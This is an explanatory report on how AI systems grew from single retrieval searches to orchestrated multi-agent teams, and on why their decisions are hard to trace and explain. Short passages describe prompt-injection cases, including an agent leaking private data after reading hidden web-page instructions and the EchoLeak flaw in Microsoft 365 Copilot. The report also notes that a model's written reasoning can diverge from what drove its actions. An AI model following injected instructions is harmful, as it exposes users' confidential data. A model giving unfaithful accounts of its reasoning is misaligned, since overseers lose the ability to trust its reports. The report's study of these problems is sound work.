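# How AI systems grew from one retrieval agent to many interacting agents, and why their decisions are hard to explain

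## What these systems are and what it means to explain a decision

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, with the model choosing each step based on the results so far. A multi-agent system uses two or more agents for one task. Companies use these systems to serve customers and write software, and a request that one search and one answer would have handled around 2020 may now pass through several agents. Researchers often make two claims about this change. The first is that interaction between agents multiplies the ways a system can fail, and the second is that the people who run the system struggle to explain how it reached a decision. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes both claims. How far either one holds depends partly on what "agent" and "explain" mean, and researchers define these words differently.

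### From a language model to a group of agents

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word or part of a word is. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so two runs on the same question can differ. Given the words "The last train to Lisbon leaves at", a model will give times of day a high probability, but if its input contains no timetable, the time in the answer may be plausible and wrong. Training on large amounts of text adjusted billions of numbers inside the model, and the answer comes from arithmetic on those numbers rather than from a rule someone wrote about trains.

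In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives the model the passages and the question together. If a passenger asks whether an airline will refund a ticket, the search finds the fare conditions and the model uses them to write an answer. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Features to Actions* that explaining such an answer means tracing how the retrieved passages influenced it. Even in this simple design, a citation under the answer doesn't show that influence, since the model might have written the same thing without the passage.

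An agent runs the model in a loop and lets it act. It acts through tool calls: short pieces of structured text that name a program and the values to run it with. Ordinary software runs the program and puts the result into the model's next input. In a small example from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, an agent searches for "pandas" and gets back "Found 5 files". Leaving out the index that marks which agent is acting, they write the loop as

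$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, \alpha_t, o_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, which begins with the task. The language model is the decision function $\pi$, which turns that history into an action $\alpha_t$. The environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and $f$ appends the action and the observation to the history. Each action therefore depends on everything before it, so a wrong search result at step two is still part of the input at step nine.

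Not every system that uses a language model is an agent in this sense. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model directs the process itself. This distinction matters for explanation because, in a workflow, someone can read the code to find out why the system searched the bookings next.

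Kim and colleagues count a system as single-agent when one loop does all the perceiving, planning and acting, however many tools it uses and however often the model reviews its own work. A multi-agent system has several such loops, which exchange messages, share memory or work under a common protocol. The system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Agents may work separately while software pools their outputs, talk to each other directly, report to an orchestrator that divides the task and combines the results, or mix these arrangements. For the refund request, an orchestrator might ask one agent to read the fare conditions and another to look up the booking. A single agent would have kept both findings in one history, but these two agents have to compress their findings into messages, and the orchestrator never receives whatever they leave out.

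Papers use the term "agentic system" differently, so a finding about agentic systems may concern one agent or many. Zhu and colleagues reserve the term for several cooperating agents, while *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) uses it interchangeably with "AI agent".

A trace records the steps of one run in order. According to Vineis and colleagues, raw traces usually contain the agent's actions, its tool calls and their outputs, timestamps, identifiers and intermediate states. When they clean a trace for analysis, they separate tool inputs from tool outputs, because the agent produced the inputs and the outside world returned the outputs. For the refund, the trace would show the search of the fare conditions, the passages retrieved, each message between agents and the final reply.

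### Three meanings of "why did it decide that?"

Suppose the airline's system refuses the refund even though the passenger sent a medical certificate. The trace is complete, and it shows that the fare agent retrieved two passages, one stating that the ticket was non-refundable and one making an exception for illness. The fare agent then sent the orchestrator a four-word message, "This fare is non-refundable." The booking agent reported that the ticket was valid and the certificate was on file. The orchestrator wrote a refusal.

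The trace gives the full sequence of events, but it doesn't establish that the passenger lost her refund because the fare agent dropped the exception. The orchestrator's instructions may lead it to refuse every claim that involves a certificate, in which case a fuller message would have changed nothing. To find out which part made the difference, someone has to restore the missing sentence and rerun the steps that follow. If the refund then goes through in nineteen runs out of twenty, against one in twenty before, the omission made the difference. That result still wouldn't explain why the fare agent's model, with both passages in its input, wrote a message that mentioned only one, which is a question about the computation inside the model.

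Answers to the first question, about events, can be more than a raw log. Vineis and colleagues split the user's goal into separate requirements. For each requirement at every step, they record whether the agent's next action treats it as settled, whether the agent's own notes and tool inputs contain evidence that it is, and whether what the environment returned contains such evidence. Four of the eight possible combinations count as mismatches. For example, there is a mismatch if an agent changes a booking as though it had confirmed the customer's identity, but nothing in the trace supports this. When an agent acts on its own earlier note and no tool output backs the note, the method labels the step "self grounded" and counts it as consistent, so it doesn't flag a false note followed by an action that fits it. Vineis and colleagues state that they don't judge whether the final answer is correct,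 and that a mismatch doesn't by itself prove a tool failed or the agent's information was wrong.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes the basic test of whether a supposed reason caused a decision, which is to vary that reason in a hypothetical scenario and check that the behaviour changes. This is harder with agents. The model's output involves chance, so one rerun proves little. The rerun also needs the same model version and settings, and the tools have to be in the same state as before, which is unlikely for a live booking database. An error may also take several steps to cause a visible failure. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a misreading at one step that narrows the reasoning two steps later, influences the choice of tool at the fourth and leads to a failure only at the seventh. Someone who inspects the seventh step alone will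 find a sensible action based on bad information.

Older explanation methods are of limited help here. SHAP, a common technique for explaining single predictions, scores each input by comparing predictions with and without it, across combinations of the other inputs. Zhu and colleagues argue that it doesn't work the same way on an agent's components, because removing the part that reads the request stops everything downstream from running, so most combinations have no meaningful result. Their argument seems right for removing whole components, but it applies much less to replacing one message and rerunning the rest, as in the refund case.

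Chaduvula and colleagues found that, on two agent benchmarks, scoring methods of this kind identified which general types of behaviour went with success across many runs, but did not reliably show which constraint a particular failed run had broken. Checking each trace against a list of behavioural rules did better at that. In the same checks, with a language model as the judge, losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This pattern across runs doesn't prove that losing track caused any particular run to fail.

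A decision may also have more than one correct explanation. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) consider an agent that sends private data to a stranger after reading a web page with hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The software around the model failed to filter the malicious page, so either blocking the page or improving the filter could have prevented the leak. Whether the page or the faulty filter is called the cause depends largely on who is asking and what they can change.

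Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this chain of thought is itself an output. Chaduvula and colleagues call it self-reported and warn that it can diverge from what drove the behaviour. This is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out which of the model's internal calculations produced a result. As Chaduvula and colleagues note, these methods explain a single step of inference, but a run has many steps.

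Knowing the sequence of events can still leave a system's decision unexplained, as a flaw called EchoLeak shows. An email with hidden instructions could make the model underlying Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The advisories were far from a complete record. Full logs would help narrow down the cause, but choosing between these two explanations would still depend largely on the model's written reasoning, which may not be reliable.

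Standards bodies draw similar but slightly different distinctions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from a framework that the American standards agency is now revising, links transparency to "what happened", explainability to "how" a decision was made, and interpretability to "why", including what the decision means to the user. None of the three specifically covers what would have changed the outcome. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that grades robots by how much information they give an accident investigator. At level 2, a robot logs its sensor inputs, the user's commands and its own movements. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them, which requires access to internal processes that are normally closed. For an agent built on a language model, the logged reasons will usually be the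 model's own written account of its reasons.

### Who asks, and what they need

A developer fixing a fault needs to know where to intervene. If passing on the full passage stops the wrong refusals, she may never need to find out why the fare agent's model dropped the exception. Most existing tools serve developers like her. Vineis and colleagues found that earlier work on traces focused on debugging and monitoring, and gave little or no attention to explanations for end users.

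*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes people in the passenger's position as seeking recourse or a way to contest the decision. She therefore needs to know which consideration counted against her and what would have changed the result, and a long log is no use for that. She may also want to know whether the system discriminates against people like her, a need that *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) raises. She can't learn this from a trace of her own case, because it requires a comparison with other people's cases. Designers often guess at what affected people want to know. For *Information That Matters* (2024), researchers instead had participants with little technical knowledge ask the questions, and then answered them.

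Regulators ask more about the system than about the passenger. Whatever the current law requires, they need evidence they can check and use to hold someone accountable. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality of such evidence may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. Under the IEEE draft, a safety certifier needs at least a technical specification and documents showing how the maker tested the system. Higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests.

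An incident investigator has the longest list of needs, since she may have to answer all three questions about a run that has already gone wrong. Ezell and colleagues group these needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. The logs should cover every model and every piece of connecting software, so she can see what each contributed. She needs access to the system because she may have to reconstruct the run. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that she may have to combine logs from different agents when one continues another's work.

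People move between these roles. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people took up the viewpoints of several roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the system and answers for what it does, may have to satisfy all four askers from one set of records. Keeping the records is a different job from making them understandable, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists the two as separate principles for agents, with auditability under design and legibility under operation.

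### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory shows what follows from its assumptions, such as how fast errors accumulate if no agent checks another's work, but not whether deployed systems meet those assumptions. A controlled experiment can show that the design itself caused a difference in results. Earlier comparisons had let tools, prompts and computing budgets vary, so Kim and colleagues kept them the same for every architecture, though their result is established only for the tasks and models they tested. Failure catalogues, which researchers compile by reading and labelling traces, show that a kind of failure occurs and how common it was in that sample, but they are weaker evidence of its causes and of how often it happens elsewhere. Benchmarks for failure attribution, the job of finding which agent caused a failed run and at which step, measure agreement with an answer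 key, so they are only as good as the method used to produce the key. Tests of stated reasoning can detect a model giving a reason that did not drive its answer, but passing such a test doesn't certify the model's other reasons. Companies that build these systems see problems at a scale outsiders cannot, but they also choose what to publish. User studies measure whether people given a trace or an explanation find the fault or understand the decision, which is different from whether they like the explanation. An incident investigation can prove that something went wrong outside a test, but it covers one case and is limited by the records that survive.

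## How the designs changed, from one search to interacting agents

Between 2020 and 2026, developers moved from systems that ran one search and wrote one answer to systems in which several agents share a task. They had a practical reason for each step, but each step also moved some decisions from code, which an operator can read, to a language model. Running one insurance claim through each design lets us count the changes.

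A homeowner claims for a kitchen floor that rotted because a pipe joint had dripped behind a cupboard for weeks. She found the leak on 3 March and reported it on 10 March. Her policy covers a sudden escape of water and excludes gradual leakage, but she paid for an endorsement, an added clause that restores cover for hidden leaks if the owner reports them within 14 days of finding them. The insurer should therefore pay, but nobody can tell that without reading the endorsement and knowing both dates.

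### One search, one answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced and named retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They objected that people could not easily update what a language model had learned or see where its answers came from, and that models sometimes made things up. They put the facts in a separate store that people could inspect and replace.

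The store was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. An encoder, a small network that turns text into a list of numbers, processed every passage in advance. A second encoder converted each question as it arrived, and the software picked the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A language model with 400 million parameters then wrote the answer. On a standard set of real search questions, this system got 44.5% exactly right. The best model without a search, though many times larger, got 36.6%.

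In one version of the system, the model read the question with each passage separately, and the system added up the results:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer made of $N$ words or parts of words, and $z$ is one of the $k$ retrieved passages. The first factor is the weight the search gives to the passage. The product is the probability of the answer given that passage. Suppose passage A has a weight of 0.6 and passage B has 0.4, and the model gives the answer "covered" a probability of 0.1 with A and 0.9 with B. The total probability is 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42, and an operator could see directly that most of it came from passage B.

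Later systems commonly put all the passages into the model's input together, which *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) takes as standard. These systems no longer sum over passages, so there is no longer an easy way to see what each one contributed.

Even in the original system, the weights given to retrieved passages weren't enough to establish where an answer came from. A second version of the system could draw on a different passage for each word. When it wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, one passage that mentioned the novel had a high weight at "Sun", and then the weights evened out. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the model was finishing the title from memory. When they gave the opening words to a model with no search, it completed the title. The system also correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which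 no retrieved passage contained the answer.

For the claim, a handler types "Does this policy cover a leaking kitchen pipe?" The software fetches the five best-matching passages from the insurer's policy documents, including the exclusion for gradual leakage. The endorsement ranks sixth, so the model never receives it and answers that the insurer won't pay. The software calls the language model only once. The code fixes one search and five passages, so the model doesn't choose where to look or how often, and there are no messages between agents. The record contains the question, the five passages and the answer.

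The mistake is easy to explain. The answer is wrong because the cut-off was five and the relevant passage ranked sixth. A developer can check this by raising the cut-off and running the question again. The design is still widely used. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts it among the most successful professional applications of language models and notes that a reader can check the answer against the documents.

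### One agent that can look again

This system searches once, before the model has read anything. A reader would think to look for an endorsement about hidden leaks only after seeing the exclusion, and by then the system has finished searching.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let the model search in the middle of its work. Earlier methods had models reason in writing without any way to check a fact, or take actions without writing out any reasoning. ReAct alternates the two, by adding written thoughts to the loop of actions and observations. Formally, Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of actions from $A$, the ones that affect the outside world, to $\hat A = A \cup L$, where $L$ is any text at all. A thought is an action $\hat a_t$ from $L$. It changes nothing outside and brings back no observation. Its only effect is to join the context for the next step:

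$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat a_t).$$

A thought can therefore influence what the model does next, though the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

In the question-answering tests, the model could search for a Wikipedia page and receive its first five sentences, look up the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues put a few handwritten example runs in the prompt. They stopped each run after seven steps on one benchmark and five on the other, because further steps didn't help.

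The ReAct loop did better than written reasoning alone at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly worse on questions that needed facts from several pages (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues labelled 200 of the runs on the several-page questions by hand. Invented facts accounted for 56% of failures in the reasoning-only runs and for none in the ReAct runs. Reasoning errors, however, rose from 16% of failures to 47%, partly because the model sometimes kept repeating the same thought and action. In another 23% of the ReAct failures, a search had returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover. A system that searches only once can't get stuck repeating its searches, and it can have only one search that returns nothing useful.

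Yao and colleagues also claimed that people could read the thoughts to understand the basis for the model's actions. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that performance on household tasks in a text game depended mainly on how closely the example runs resembled the new task, rather than on mixing reasoning with action or on the particular content of the reasoning. Even when a thought seems to explain the action that follows, it may have had little influence on that action.

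Builders also gave agents more sources to search. A company's holiday rules may sit in a document index and its revenue figures in a database, while yesterday's central bank announcement is on the web. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses examples like these to argue that no single index serves every question. A keyword rule or a small trained classifier can choose the source. The keyword rule is quick and easy to read, but it fails on ambiguous questions. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a single-agent design in which the agent examines the question and picks the source itself. The survey recommends this design for systems with few tools, because it is simple to build and needs less computing than a group of agents.

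A system also needs a way to detect poor search results. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small separate model to score each retrieved passage for relevance, on a scale from −1 to 1. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the useful parts of the passages. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all, rewrites the question as keywords and searches the web. Otherwise, it keeps the useful parts and also searches the web. Yan and colleagues added this middle option after early trials showed that, with only two options, the results depended too heavily on the accuracy of the scores. On one dataset they set the thresholds at 0.59 and −0.99, so the system discarded everything only when every passage got nearly the lowest possible score.

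In this system, code determines when to search again. An operator who wants to know why it searched the web can check a score and a threshold. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) instead uses instructions that let an agent rewrite the query and search again if it thinks the documents "can be further improved". The model makes that judgement without a threshold, so the operator can inspect only the new query and whatever the model wrote beside it.

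A single agent can handle the insurance claim using three sources: the policy documents, the claims database and the web. It first searches the policy documents and finds the exclusion. It then queries the claims database, which returns the plumber's report, the two dates and a note that this customer bought an endorsement. It searches the policy documents again and finds the clause. Finally, it checks the web for frost that week, finds none, and answers that the insurer should pay.

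That makes five model calls, four of them leading to a search. At each call, the agent either searches one of three sources, wording the query itself, or stops. Four searches over three sources allow 3⁴ = 81 different sequences of sources, not counting differences in wording. There are still no messages between agents, and one history holds every query, result and thought in order.

The agent could just as easily have stopped after its first search and refused the claim, and every line of that shorter record would look reasonable. The fixed search missed the endorsement because of a number in the code, but the agent would have missed it because the model stopped searching. The record would show that the model stopped, but not why.

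### Agents that talk to each other

In 2023, researchers began to have models talk to other models. Earlier chat systems needed a person to steer the conversation, and someone who knew nothing about trading would struggle to direct a model that was writing trading software. To reduce this human effort, *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) had a second model steer the conversation.

A person supplies an idea and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. One agent turns the idea into a specific task. An "AI user" playing the trader then gives an instruction, an "AI assistant" playing the programmer responds with a solution, and the pair repeat this until the AI user decides that the task is done. If $M_t$ is the conversation so far, the next instruction and solution are

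$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}).$$

Both agents work from the same conversation, so no information is lost between them at this stage. But Li and colleagues found problems that a single agent doesn't have. The agents swapped roles, the assistant repeated instructions instead of carrying them out, and some conversations never ended. Their prompts include the line "Never flip roles!" A model, rather than a person or a rule in code, also now determined whether the work was finished.

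Other researchers used several agents to check answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model answer the same question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. The aim was to catch invented facts and faulty reasoning. Explaining the final answer requires finding out when each copy changed its answer, and whether it did so because of another copy's argument or only because most of the others disagreed.

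Some designs for software development copy the division of labour in a company. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into design, coding and testing, and splits these into subtasks. Two agents handle each subtask, one giving instructions and the other proposing solutions, until they agree. Because models could read only a limited amount of text at once, ChatDev passes only the agreed solutions to the next phase, not the conversations that produced them. Qian and colleagues say this keeps agents focused and lets people inspect the intermediate results. However, the testing agents don't receive the design agents' reasons for rejecting an alternative. The operator may still have a log of the design conversation, but that conversation had no direct effect on the testing.

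In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) worried that errors would spread when one model's output became another's input, and compared free conversation between agents to the telephone game. They organized the agents into an assembly line with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. The agents exchange documents in fixed formats instead of chatting. Each posts its documents to a shared pool, subscribes to the kinds it needs, and starts work only when everything it depends on has arrived. The engineer runs its own code against tests and retries up to three times. An investigator can check a requirements document with fixed headings much more easily than a long chat, although an agent can still put a false statement under the right heading.

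Hong and colleagues report that MetaGPT produced more coherent software than earlier chat-based systems, and Qian and colleagues report that ChatDev beat MetaGPT. Each team used its own tasks and measures, so neither result settles which design is better.

Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) introduced *AutoGen*, a general toolkit for building such conversations. They expected these conversations to work for three reasons: chat models can respond to feedback, differently configured agents can combine their abilities, and models do better when a hard task is broken into simpler ones. An agent that receives a message automatically replies to the sender unless a stopping condition applies, so the conversation runs without a separate program directing it. For larger groups, a manager picks the next speaker and passes each reply on to everyone. In one of their systems, an assistant that can't find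 the answer in the retrieved text replies "UPDATE CONTEXT", which triggers another search.

This makes the order of events harder to predict than in a fixed workflow. For example, an insurer's fraud check might be skipped because of how an agent phrased its last message.

Agent counts in this literature are not always comparable because papers define "agent" differently. AutoGen counts a program that only executes code as an agent, and it even allows a person to act through one. This report requires an agent to have a language model that chooses actions, so some systems described as "two-agent" have only one agent by this definition.

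### An orchestrator with specialised workers

Builders also had reasons to divide the work under a coordinator. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that as tasks grow, the skills they need begin to conflict within a single agent's instructions, limited context and aims. At an insurer, for example, an agent told to look for fraud may read the policy less generously than one told to find what the customer is owed. Privacy can be another reason. *Talk to Right Specialists* (2025) describes systems in which each agent answers questions from its own documents without exposing them to the others. Separate agents can also search at the same time.

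*Magentic-One* (2024) describes an orchestrator that runs two loops. In the outer loop, the orchestrator writes a task ledger of the facts it has, the facts it must look up or work out, and its educated guesses. It then reads a description of each team member and writes a plan. In the inner loop, it keeps a progress ledger by answering five questions at every step, including whether the team is making progress, and assigns the next piece of work. If the team stalls for several steps, the orchestrator revises the task ledger and the plan and tries again. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) lists the team members as one agent for the web, one for files, one for writing code, and a terminal that runs programs and contains no language model.

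The ledgers are useful to an investigator because they separate established facts from guesses. But according to *AgentX* (2025), which tested Magentic-One against two other designs, a worker sends the next agent its reflection on what the tools returned rather than its full context.

For the claim, the insurer now sets up an orchestrator with an evidence agent, a policy agent and a fraud agent. In its first call, the orchestrator plans the work and sends three instructions. Each worker uses three model calls, two to call tools and one to write a report. The evidence agent reports a slow hidden leak and gives the two dates. The policy agent reports that the policy excludes gradual leakage unless the customer has an endorsement. The fraud agent reports no earlier claims of this kind. In its second call, the orchestrator asks the policy agent whether this customer has the endorsement. The policy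 agent searches once more and replies, using two more model calls. In its third call, the orchestrator approves the claim.

| Design | Model calls | Tool calls or searches | Messages between agents | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1 | 1 | 0 | Question, five passages, answer |
| One agent, three sources | 5 | 4 | 0 | One history in order |
| Orchestrator, three workers | 14 | 7 | 8 | Four histories and the messages that connect them |

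The orchestrator makes three of the fourteen calls, and the workers make the other eleven. The eight messages are four instructions and four replies. Magentic-One would use more calls, since its orchestrator lists facts and writes a plan, then consults the progress ledger before each worker's turn. With four worker turns, its orchestrator would make about eight calls instead of three.

The correct decision depended on the word "unless" in the policy agent's first report. Without it, the orchestrator would have had no reason to ask about the endorsement and would probably have refused. The full clause would have stayed in the policy agent's history, as the exception for illness did in the airline case.

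### Four topologies

An orchestrator is one way to arrange the same three workers. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies. In an independent system, the agents have no contact with each other, and a program joins their outputs. In the version they tested, the program doesn't compare the outputs or take a vote. For the claim, it could produce a letter that cites the exclusion in one paragraph and reports an unremarkable hidden leak in the next, without connecting the two.

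In a decentralised system, every agent can message every other, usually over several rounds, and they try to reach agreement. The policy agent could learn directly from the evidence agent that the leak was hidden, and look for the endorsement without anyone telling it to. In a centralised system, messages pass only between the orchestrator and the workers. The orchestrator has the chance to catch a mistake, but anything it misunderstands affects the whole decision. A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct messages between workers. If the evidence agent tells the policy agent that the leak was sudden, and the policy agent's report relies on this, the orchestrator may never see where the claim came from.

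The table shows the maximum number of model calls three workers could make on the claim, calculated with Kim and colleagues' formulas. It leaves out the few extra calls needed to combine results. It assumes up to three calls per worker in each round and two rounds wherever the agents communicate, plus one round of direct messages for the hybrid. The last column shows the coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, that Kim and colleagues measured on their own benchmark tasks.

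| Topology | Who can message whom | Most worker calls on the claim | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent to the joining program | 9 | 58% |
| Decentralised | Every agent to every other | 18 | 263% |
| Centralised | Orchestrator to and from each worker | 18 | 285% |
| Hybrid | As centralised, plus some direct messages | 27 | 515% |

Whether the extra work improves the result depends heavily on the task. The number of calls is a poor guide to how hard a system is to investigate. The centralised and decentralised systems are both limited to 18 calls, but an investigator of the centralised system can start from the orchestrator's history and trace each report back to its worker. The decentralised system has no such starting point, because any agent may have changed any other's view in either round.

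Real systems don't always fit these four types. Debate is decentralised and Magentic-One is centralised, but MetaGPT's assembly line, where each agent waits for the previous one's documents, is neither. Designers can also combine the types in layers. The hierarchical systems described in the survey *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* have a top agent that directs others below it, so a finding may be summarised two or more times before it reaches the agent that decides.

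### Tools and agents from different makers

Until late 2024, connecting an agent to a new tool usually meant writing a connector for that pair. Ten applications and twenty tools could need 200 connectors. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format. Each application and each tool needs to support MCP only once, which takes 30 implementations instead of 200 connectors.

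The tool's maker runs an MCP server, which on request sends the application the names, descriptions and required inputs of its tools. The application adds these to the model's input. When the model writes a tool call, the application forwards it to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. This kind of structured access can be much faster than having an agent read web pages. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), agents that browsed ordinary pages took about 281 seconds per task, while agents with a search index or a programming interface averaged about 54. MCP was only one of the faster options, and the agents with a search index gave the best value for money.

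An explanation must now cover the tool descriptions, because the model uses them to decide what to call. In the *AgentX* tests, each MCP server belonged to one of Magentic-One's workers, and the orchestrator had only descriptions of the workers, written to match their tools. Suppose a weather service rewords its description so that the service seems relevant to any water damage. The insurer's agent may start calling it on every claim, even though the insurer has changed nothing. To explain those calls later, the insurer needs a copy of the description as it was when the agent made them.

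Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to other agents. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent sends it a task and receives progress updates and a result. The design lets agents cooperate without revealing their memory, tools or internal workings. Companies want this because a fraud-detection firm, for example, won't sell access to its agent if customers can copy its methods.

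If the insurer replaces its own fraud agent with one from such a firm, the claim may take the same fourteen calls and eight messages, but the insurer's record covers only eleven of the calls. For the other three, it has only the question it sent and the answer "low risk". If the answer had been "high risk" and the insurer had refused the claim, it would have to ask the firm for the reason. The firm may have kept no record, or may have updated its model since.

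By 2026, Qi and colleagues were describing a shift from building capable individual agents to designing the structures that coordinate many of them. The choice of structure matters more as groups grow. If $n$ agents can all message each other, they form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four agents, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. One orchestrator with 999 workers forms only 999 pairs, but it has to read everything the workers send.

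Some designs keep the state of the work outside the conversation. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research with a ledger that gives each task an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Software checks that the fields are complete and consistent, and the paper argues that this stops agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made. On the insurance claim, such a ledger would show that the policy agent owned the endorsement check and had finished it. With a hundred agents, that makes it much quicker to find whose history to open. But a status of "done" doesn't show whether the agent searched the right document, and a check for complete fields wouldn't catch the error.

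A shared pool like MetaGPT's also avoids large numbers of separate messages, since each agent posts once and the others read what they need. A log of posts shows who wrote what and when, but it doesn't show which agents had read a post before they acted unless the software also logs every read. In a pool of a thousand agents, as many as 999 could read a single false post.

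## Theory of how errors multiply and causes become shared

The damage from a false post depends on whether the agents that read it repeat, ignore or correct it. The simplest theory of compounding errors treats a task as a series of steps, each with its own chance of going wrong, and leaves those responses out.

### Errors along a chain

Suppose every step fails with probability $p$, a failure at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and any failure ruins the result. A task of $m$ steps then succeeds with probability

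$$(1-p)^m.$$

At a 2% error rate per step, a two-step task succeeds 96% of the time and a forty-step task succeeds 45% of the time. If the system catches and repairs half of the errors as they happen, the effective rate is 1% and the forty-step task succeeds 67% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to argue that better models alone won't make long workflows reliable, because a hundred-step task succeeds only 36.6% of the time even if each step is 99% accurate.

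The formula depends on the number of steps, not the number of agents. A single agent that takes forty steps has the same 45% chance of an error-free run as a team that takes forty steps in total. In this model, adding agents lowers that chance only if it adds steps or makes each step less reliable. It often adds steps. On the insurance claim, the single agent made 5 model calls and the orchestrator's team made 14, so at a 2% error rate per call, the chance of an error-free run falls from 90% to 75%.

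Handing work over can also make the steps less reliable. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, applies the data processing inequality, a standard result from information theory, to handoffs. A message can't carry more information about a result than the sender's history contains, so a handoff can lose information, as the fare agent's did, but can't add any. Banu concludes that splitting a strictly sequential task helps only if the next agent has a skill or an information source that the previous one lacked.

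The formula can also be too pessimistic, because not every error is fatal. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) ties failure to mistakes at a few key points in the text. If only ten of the forty steps could ruin the result, the success rate would be 82%. Agents may also repair earlier mistakes. Suppose each step spoils sound work 2% of the time and repairs faulty work 20% of the time. The chance that the work is faulty then levels off at

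$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.20}\approx 9\%,$$

and a forty-step run ends well about 91% of the time instead of 45%.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how agents respond to faulty input instead of assuming a fixed error rate per step. They studied six multi-agent workflows and three Qwen models, and used the agents' separate responses to predict how far errors would spread through each system. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. How agents handle each other's mistakes therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a fixed rate omits it.

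### Outputs combined without a check

Agents can also work side by side on separate parts of a task. If software joins $n$ outputs without checking them, and one bad part spoils the whole, the result fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Banu divides this by $p$, the chance that one agent fails on one part, to get an amplification factor:

$$A=\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}\le n.$$

$A$ can't exceed $n$ because the chance that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. With three workers that each err 10% of the time, the result fails 27.1% of the time and $A$ is 2.71. If a hub reads every output and catches a share $d$ of the errors, the limit falls to $n(1-d)$. A hub that catches half the errors lowers the failure rate to 14.3% and $A$ to 1.43.

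The word "amplification" is a little misleading here, because the factor compares three agents doing three parts with one agent doing one part. A single agent that did all three parts at the same error rate would also fail 27.1% of the time. The bound therefore describes how the chance of failure rises with the number of unchecked parts, and is not evidence that three agents do worse than one at the same job. The error amplification that Kim and colleagues measured is instead a ratio of error rates across whole benchmarks, and Banu warns against using it to estimate $n$ or $d$.

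The calculation also assumes that the hub never introduces errors. In practice an orchestrator is a language model, and it can misread three correct reports. If it turned correct work into a wrong answer 15% of the time, those errors would cancel the whole benefit of catching half the workers' errors.

A reviewer is less useful still if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Suppose an agent errs with probability $p$ and its reviewer misses errors with the same probability. Banu gives the chance that an error gets past both as

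$$p^2(1-\rho)+\rho p,$$

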